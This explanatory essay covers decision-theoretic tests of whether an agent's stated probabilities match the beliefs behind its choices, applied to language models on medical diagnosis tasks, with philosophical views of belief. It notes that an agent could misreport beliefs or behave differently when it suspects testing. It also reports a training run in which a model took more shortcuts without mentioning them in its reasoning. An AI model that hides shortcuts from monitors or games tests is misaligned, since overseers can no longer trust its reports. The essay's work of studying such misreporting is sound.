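In the middle row, the doctor picked out the patients who were more likely to be ill, but reported the same probability for all 100. No cost ratio can explain this. A doctor who believed that every patient had a 20% chance of pneumonia would have the same expected utilities for all of them, so any difference in treatment would be unrelated to who was ill. The bottom row shows that a report can pass the test and still be wrong about how common pneumonia is.

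Even a doctor who makes up probabilities and treats patients at random would pass the test, because neither the reports nor the decisions would be related to whether the patients are ill.

#### The monotonicity test

The agent's choices should also shift in a consistent direction as its reported probability rises. For each act, let

d(a) = u(a, ill) − u(a, healthy)

This is how much better the act turns out when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose the agent's choice probabilities are λ when it thinks the probability of illness is p, and λ′ when it thinks the probability is a higher number, p′. At p, λ must be at least as good as λ′, and at p′ the reverse must hold. Adding the two comparisons cancels the penalties and leaves

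(p′ − p) × Σ [λ′(a) − λ(a)]d(a) ≥ 0

Since p′ is larger than p, the average d of the agent's choices cannot fall as the probability rises. Under the strictly convex penalty, this average must rise whenever the choice probabilities change. This condition is the two-state form of cyclic monotonicity. With more states, the analyst compares any number of beliefs arranged in a circle, and the penalties cancel in the same way.

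For a doctor who wants to treat the ill and spare the healthy, d is higher for treating than for not treating, by the sum of the harms of the two mistakes. The condition then just means that the doctor must not treat less often as the reported probability rises. With three acts, it is less obvious. Suppose the doctor can diagnose pneumonia, rule it out or defer the decision:

| Reported probability | Diagnoses | Defers | Rules out |
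|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 75% | 20% | 5% |

These choices pass the check even though deferral becomes more common and then less common. If d is 0 for ruling out, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the average d rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.85.

The analyst doesn't know the real values of d, so a computer searches for values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest increase as large as possible. Here the best value for deferring is about 0.44, and the average then rises by 0.375 at each step. If the smallest increase found this way is positive, as it is here, the result is a clear pass. If it is negative, no values of d fit.

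The test allows any utilities, including strange ones. A doctor who treated patients less often as the reported probability of illness rose would pass, because a preference for leaving ill patients untreated would explain those decisions. But a doctor who treated 20% of patients at a reported probability of 10%, 60% at 40% and 30% at 80% would fail, because with only two acts, no utilities can explain a treatment rate that rises and then falls.

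### What passing both tests means

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are necessary, and that they are jointly sufficient if the penalty is allowed to have flat stretches. These stretches sometimes leave the agent indifferent between several sets of choice probabilities. If a record passes both conditions, they can construct an agent that actually holds the reported probabilities and would produce the same record. Monotonicity guarantees that some penalty makes the observed choice frequencies optimal at each reported probability. Independence lets this agent choose using only the reported probability and still treat the ill and the healthy as often as the real agent did.

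An analyst therefore cannot devise a stricter test that is fair to every agent in this class if they see only reports, acts and outcomes for one kind of decision and know nothing about the utilities.

But an agent can pass both tests and still misreport its beliefs. Suppose a doctor halves the odds of pneumonia before reporting them. Patients with the same reported odds still have the same odds according to the doctor's beliefs, so the independence test finds nothing. Halving also keeps the patients in the same order, so the choices still shift in the right direction as the reported odds change. If the doctor's cost ratio is 3, the doctor starts treating when the odds reach 1/3 but reports them as 1/6. An analyst who trusts the report will conclude that the cost ratio is 6.

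The analyst might catch this doctor by comparing the reports with how many patients turn out to be ill, but only if the analyst assumes that the doctor's real beliefs are accurate. A doctor who sincerely underestimates every patient's odds of illness and has a cost ratio of 6 would give the same reports and make the same decisions. A sophisticated agent could also act on its false reports whenever it suspects it is being tested.

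### Testing language models on medical cases

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that an expert in pediatrics had built, one for children with fever and one for crying infants. For each task, they took 200 cases and asked the language model each question five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

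The tests covered Llama-4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning settings. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the results may not hold for those.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted who was ill from the reported probability alone, and then from the probability and the model's act together. If the report left nothing out, adding the act should not help. The table shows how much adding the act reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks, along with the average margin in the monotonicity test.

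| Model | Error reduction from adding the act | 95% interval | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

The reports of every model except Llama therefore left out fairly little. The task also mattered, since adding the act reduced the error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Correcting the probabilities to match the real frequencies did not eliminate the failures. We would expect this if the problem is missing information rather than a consistent bias.

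These failures could occur even if the models were hiding nothing. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probability typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model's reports vary randomly around an underlying estimate and its decisions depend on that estimate, the decisions will contain information that a single report lacks. Rounding the reports would have a similar effect.

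In the monotonicity test, 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly passed. Six more were consistent with choices that never shifted in the wrong direction but may sometimes not have shifted at all. Only Llama on the fever task clearly failed. No model clearly passed on the diabetes task. Llama's average margin looks respectable mainly because it scored very high on the crying task.

The researchers also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reports. This changed the answers of DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5 by about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's answers changed by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation, so it is unclear which answers an analyst should treat as its beliefs.

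Another check tested whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. If a doctor thinks half of a group of patients smoke, and gives smokers a 30% chance of pneumonia and the others 10%, the doctor should give a randomly chosen patient from the group a 20% chance. The models often violated this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. An agent can act on the probabilities it reports even if they are inconsistent.

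### Comparing stated and inferred cost ratios

The same four models and tasks appear in a study from May 2026, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, which asks whether models can describe their own utilities. Yamin and colleagues assumed that a wrong diagnosis, a missed case and a deferral each have a fixed cost. If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a missed case k and a deferral c, the expected costs are

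- 1 − p for diagnosing the condition,
- p × k for ruling it out, and
- c for deferring.

With k = 3 and c = 0.5, for example, the model should rule out the condition when p is below 1/6, diagnose it when p is above 1/2, and defer in between. The researchers took p from the model's report and used the logit model to fit k and c to its decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use, both for the task in general and for particular patients.

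The table shows how often the models' decisions were best under different sets of costs. For the last column, the researchers included the model's own reported probability in the question and estimated the costs again from the new decisions.

| Model | Costs stated for the task | Costs stated for each patient | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with the probability in the question |
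|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions fitted their decisions poorly, and asking about a particular patient did not reliably help. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed case than a wrong diagnosis. The students in the tuberculosis study had instead given missed cases more weight in their choices than in their statements.

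The inferred costs have an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model weighs harms in a subtle way. Some models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral is enough to explain. On the diabetes task, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its stated costs matched none. Even so, a stated cost ratio that matches no decisions is a bad description of how the model decides.

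For the last column of the table, the question included probabilities that the models had already reported in separate conversations. This added no medical information, so their decisions should have changed little if they had been relying on the same numbers all along. Instead they deferred less, as if deferral had become more costly, and GPT-5 with high reasoning followed a single cost rule in every case. The models can clearly use an explicit probability, but they seem to decide somewhat differently without one.

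Random errors in the reports had little effect on the inferred ratios. Noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5%, and using the average of five reports changed it by less than 2%. Unlike random noise, which largely averages out over many cases, a consistent distortion would still bias the estimates. They would be wrong by a factor of two if a model, like the doctor above, always reported half the odds it acted on.

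### Can instructions change the costs?

A hospital might want to tell a model how bad it considers each mistake. The researchers tried this by stating the three costs in the question and re-estimating the model's costs from its new decisions. The inferred costs usually moved towards the stated ones but often stopped short or went too far.

GPT-5 with high reasoning came closest to the target most often. It still moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of the settings, compared with 25% for the version with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot.

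The researchers then asked whether separating beliefs from costs helps predict the effect of an instruction. Before giving a model new costs, they calculated how much its decisions would improve if it adopted those costs exactly and kept its reported probabilities. The correlation between the predicted and actual improvements was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted, but they could infer those only from the new decisions, so they could not have made this second calculation in advance.

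The method worked less well for beliefs. When the researchers gave the models the correct probability for each patient, the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. Besides giving the models better information, the correct probability had changed how they appeared to weigh the possible mistakes. Accounting for this change raised the correlation to 0.75. An analyst who supplies a better probability to correct a model's beliefs may therefore also change this weighting.

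### Is written reasoning the calculation itself?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes down a probability of pneumonia, a cost ratio and the expected loss of each act before it decides, the report seems complete, and an analyst can check every step.

The model's decision may depend on these steps. In the May study, including a probability in the question strongly affected the models' decisions, and a number that a model writes for itself could have a similar effect. But the reasoning may still leave out something that matters to the decision.

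*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The first figure on its own would look like an improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

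The training run shows that training can change what a model writes about its decisions without changing the decisions to match. If the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model probably considered it, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't, especially if training has penalised such mentions. The figures come from a single training run with an unusual mistake, so they don't show how often reasoning is incomplete in other models.

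An analyst can treat a probability in the reasoning like any other report and apply the same tests. If the model's act still helps to predict who is ill once the written probability is known, that probability left something out. But the tests detect missing information about the state, not missing motives. Suppose a drug company pays a doctor for each prescription, and the doctor prescribes more often as a result but never mentions the payments. If the payments are unrelated to who is ill, the doctor can pass both tests. A better test is to change the payment and see whether the prescriptions change while the written reasons stay the same.

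## Do the inferred probabilities and utilities describe anything in the agent?

Suppose a doctor's prescriptions, bets and reports all fit a probability of pneumonia of 0.25 and a cost ratio of 2.5. An analyst can use these numbers to predict the doctor's next decision without knowing whether they correspond to anything in the doctor's mind. But when several pairs of probability and cost ratio fit the same behaviour, it matters whether one pair is the true one or all are equally good descriptions.

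### Numbers as a summary of choices

According to the view that makes the fewest assumptions, the doctor's preferences are fundamental, and the probabilities and utilities are only a convenient way to describe the pattern in them. The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* calls this view constructivism.

One advantage of treating the inferred probabilities and utilities as a summary of the agent's choices is that the agent doesn't have to store them. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a robot with a probability and a utility for every combination of 50 independent yes-or-no facts. Without shortcuts, the robot would need to store more than two quadrillion numbers. Expected utility theory concerns which acts an agent chooses, not how it chooses them. A doctor with good habits may do better by the theory's standard than one who stops to calculate,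 because calculating takes time.

Constructivists can also set aside questions that no choice could answer. In the version of the example where Mr Smith is downhearted, he thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success but bets like a man who gives it a 2/3 chance. For a constructivist, the two probabilities describe his bets equally well. This is hard to accept, because Mrs Smith wants to know what her husband thinks, and one of the two answers would mislead her.

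The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that choices do not even reveal preferences unless the observer knows what the agent believes. Shakespeare's Romeo drinks poison because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead. An observer who ignored this belief would conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. A constructivist can reply that Romeo did prefer drinking the poison to not drinking it. But he would have lost this preference if someone had told him that Juliet was alive, and to predict that, the observer has to treat his belief as separate from his choice.

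### Beliefs as the best interpretation

Interpretivists, including the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson, hold that an agent has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by Goldstein and Lederman. In this version, a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

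This is close to how people learn about each other's beliefs in ordinary life. We conclude that a friend expects rain from what she says and does, without examining her brain. If a hypothesis about her beliefs correctly predicted everything she would do and say, it is hard to see what more it would need in order to be true. Interpretivists also set a stricter standard for the numbers than constructivists do. A good interpretation has to predict what the agent would do in new situations, so later behaviour can show that it was wrong.

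However, several interpretations may predict equally well, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's doctors, who wrote the same prescriptions for opposite reasons. Lewis added a principle of charity, under which the interpreter favours the beliefs and desires that the agent ought to have, given its experience. Elliott defends Lewis's theory against common objections but sees a gap in it, described in *Published & Forthcoming*, Elliott's annotated list of papers. Lewis identified mental states by the causes and effects they typically have. If "typically" just means "in most cases", almost anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and any desires at all. Elliott thinks interpretivists can repair this, but only by changing what makes an interpretation a good fit.

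### Beliefs as causes of choices

Realists hold that probabilities and utilities represent internal states that cause choices, so choices are fallible evidence of those states. Their best argument is that beliefs do much more than produce choices. Following the philosopher David Christensen, Meacham and Weisberg point out in *Rejecting Representationalism* that beliefs also affect fear and anger, and that emotions can interfere with the effect of beliefs on choices. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off a desk. An analyst who saw only the choice might conclude that they thought the insect was dangerous.

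Eriksson and Hájek (2007) gave a more extreme example, a Zen monk who has beliefs but no preferences. The monk may be quite sure that it will rain, but he doesn't care what happens, so he would never prefer one bet to another. If this monk is possible, having a degree of belief can't simply consist in having certain preferences. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that we should take degrees of belief as basic instead of defining them in terms of something else.

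One possible reply is that the monk's belief would still affect his choices if he began to care about something. Belief can be a kind of state that usually guides choices even if it guides none of this monk's. This reply preserves the connection between belief and choice, but anyone who gives it must accept that the monk's belief is something other than his actual preferences.

### Zynda's construction

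Even if an agent's preferences meet all of Savage's conditions, the analyst needs to assume a decision rule to get from them to probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed this by changing the agent's beliefs and decision rule together. Start with the agent's probability p for each event E, and define

b(E) = 9p(E) + 1

An impossible event now has a degree of belief of 1, and a certain event has 10. These numbers don't follow the laws of probability, even on a scale that goes up to 10. If the doctor's probability of pneumonia is 0.25, then b is 3.25 for pneumonia and 7.75 for no pneumonia, which add up to 11 instead of 10.

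The agent then chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ [b(s)u(a,s) − u(a,s)]

Since b(s) − 1 is 9p(s), this sum is always nine times the expected utility, so both rules rank every set of acts in the same order. For example, give a needless treatment a utility of −1, a missed case −2.5, and the two correct decisions 0:

| Beliefs and rule | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, with expected utility | −0.75 | −0.625 |
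| Zynda's beliefs, with Zynda's rule | −6.75 | −5.625 |
| Zynda's beliefs, with the expected utility formula | −7.75 | −8.125 |

The first two rows favour not treating, but the last favours treating, which shows why the rule has to change along with the beliefs.

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability distribution only if we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Zynda concluded that an agent can be representable as having probabilities without actually having them. A well-known argument starts from conditions on rational preferences and concludes that rational people's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. It needs a further premise to rule out such agents.

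It is less clear that Zynda's agent really has different beliefs. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares the case to measuring length. We could use a scale on which the number for two rods laid end to end is the product of their separate numbers instead of the sum. We would have to rewrite some laws of physics, but the rods would be as long as before. Similarly, anyone can turn 3.25 back into 0.25 without knowing anything about the agent's utilities, so the draft treats Zynda's version as another way of writing the same beliefs.

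The draft does not extend this treatment to the rescaling argument, in which state-dependent utilities compensate for different probabilities. In that argument the analyst can choose a different weight for each state, so no fixed conversion links the old probabilities to the new ones, and two events that were equally likely before may no longer be. The draft also distinguishes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser from someone with different beliefs and an attitude to risk that exactly compensates for them. So Zynda's example may be only a change of scale, but his general point applies to these other cases, where the agents seem to differ in what they believe or value.

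### What representation theorems can still do

Meacham and Weisberg extend the distinction between being representable as something and actually being it. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes acquires the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his own old preferences. Savage's theorem would assign Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind.

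Closing this gap requires assuming that the numbers from the theorem match the agent's beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this assumption is an empirical claim or a definition. As an empirical claim about real people, it conflicts with a lot of evidence. For example, many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could limit the claim to people whose preferences fit the theory perfectly, but we have never met anyone like that, so we have no evidence about how their minds would work.

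If the match is true by definition, no evidence can count against it, but the numbers may have little to do with the ordinary meaning of belief and desire. Decision theory would also be useless as advice, because anyone who had probabilities and utilities in this sense would automatically maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg prefer to start from the everyday notions of confidence and desire and let psychologists find out what, if anything, those notions correspond to.

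Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, accepts that representation theorems depend on an assumed decision rule, and that an agent can be represented as having certain probabilities and utilities without actually having them. But Elliott argues that someone who characterises beliefs largely by preferences doesn't have to be a constructivist, because beliefs could be real internal states that we identify partly by the preferences they typically produce. A representation theorem would then show which preferences are enough to measure those states, provided we know the agent's decision rule.

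Elliott also thinks Savage's theorem is badly suited to describing people. It can assign the doctor a probability of pneumonia, but not a probability of "I will prescribe antibiotics" or "this patient will get a needless treatment", because these depend on what the doctor does. Some philosophers deny that people can have probabilities for acts they are still deciding about. Elliott argues that they can, and so that Savage's theorem leaves out some of the doctor's beliefs.

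Elliott's solution is to develop theorems specifically for describing people. One of them, also from 2017, covers agents who make logical mistakes, have incoherent beliefs, and maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. This answers part of Meacham and Weisberg's objection, since such agents are much more like real people. An analyst using the theorem would still have to show that people maximise expected utility for those gambles.

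### A test on language models

If interpretivists are right, we can test whether something has beliefs by checking how well the beliefs we attribute to it predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder did this with nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

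For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a choice of ranges, or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these had no further instructions, and the rest specified when to say yes in three equivalent ways. For example, the model might have to

- screen if the probability of disease was at least 1/3,
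- treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless screening, or
- decide whether to accept a bet that gained 2 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represented the model's belief about each case. For each decision j, they used the equation

log odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log(z/(1 − z))

where βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the model's answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict the others.

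#### Results by capability

When the researchers predicted the most capable models' decisions from their probability judgements, or the reverse, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy generally rose with capability.

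Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation to two domains and applied it to the third, or fitted it to two wordings of the instructions and applied it to the other. This matters because an equation fitted to enough examples of one kind of decision might predict more decisions of that kind without involving anything like a belief. Giving each case two numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, barely changed the predictions.

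#### Are stated probabilities good measurements?

For the best models, the researchers could get most of this information by asking for a single probability. That answer gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance they got from all the other answers. Stated probabilities from weaker models were less informative.

A model's stated probability can be informative even if the model doesn't act on that number. Smolin and Wilder estimated the value of z at which each model switched from "no" to "yes" and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. The researchers suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities.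 If so, an analyst could use the models' reports to tell which patients they consider more likely to be ill, but not to calculate the models' cost ratios.

#### Beliefs that change during reasoning

The same language model may reason differently each time it answers a question. To see whether this affects its beliefs, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about every case five separate times. They then sampled five stated probabilities from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them.

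One answer helped to predict another even when the two followed different pieces of reasoning, but the prediction was usually better when they followed the same one. The model's answers therefore depend partly on a tendency common to all its conversations and partly on its reasoning in each one. An analyst who asks for a probability in a new conversation may not get the probability that the model used in an earlier decision.

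People may also form some beliefs only when asked about them. *Knightian Uncertainty from a Bayesian perspective* points out that someone who has never thought about an event has no probability for it in memory, and that their answer may depend on their mood or the question's wording. Like Manski, the essay suggests using a range of probabilities in such cases.

#### Does this show that the models have beliefs?

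For an interpretivist, these results are good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs, at least about questions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A simple formula that calculated each patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and used the result to answer all 16 prompts, would also pass the test, yet many people would say it has no beliefs. An interpretivist could accept that the formula has very limited beliefs, or require an agent to succeed in a much wider range of situations.

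The test doesn't settle Zynda's question either. Smolin and Wilder chose to put z on the same scale as the model's stated probabilities. With suitable changes to the equation, a belief on a scale from 1 to 10 would predict the answers equally well.

### A revealed probability need not be a reasonable one

Inferred beliefs, whatever they are, may be badly wrong. The man who starved because he feared poison may still have maximised expected utility perfectly. Suppose he considered death by poison 10% worse than death by hunger and expected no other food. On his last day, refusing to eat meant certain death by hunger, while eating would kill him only if the food was poisoned. Refusing was best if he thought the probability of poison was at least 1/1.1, or about 91%.

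Expected utility theory doesn't rule out such a belief. It requires his beliefs to be consistent with each other and with his choices, but whether they are reasonable depends on his evidence. If he initially put the probability of poison at 0.1%, he would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely with poison as without it to reach 91%. A strange taste that was ten times as likely in poisoned food would bring him only to about 1%. He could also have reached 91% from weak evidence if he was already very suspicious, but then we would have to ask whether he had good reason to be.

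With many similar cases, the analyst can compare revealed probabilities with what happens. If a doctor's bets reveal a 25% probability of pneumonia for each patient in a large group, but only 5% of them have it, the doctor's probabilities are too high. Those probabilities may still predict the doctor's decisions very well. Likewise, a language model that got the risk of kidney disease exactly backwards could do as well as an accurate one on Smolin and Wilder's main test if it made the same mistake in all its answers.

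Choices may fit expected utility theory without being sensible given what the agent wants. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man, Jones, who wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could behave in exactly the same way. A realist can say that Jones acted irrationally by acting against his own desire, but a constructivist who looks only at his choices has no grounds for criticising him.

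Interpretivists who follow Lewis apply a principle of charity, favouring reasonable beliefs when several interpretations fit. If an analyst attributes a belief to the doctor partly because it is reasonable, the analyst can't then use that belief as evidence that the doctor is reasonable.
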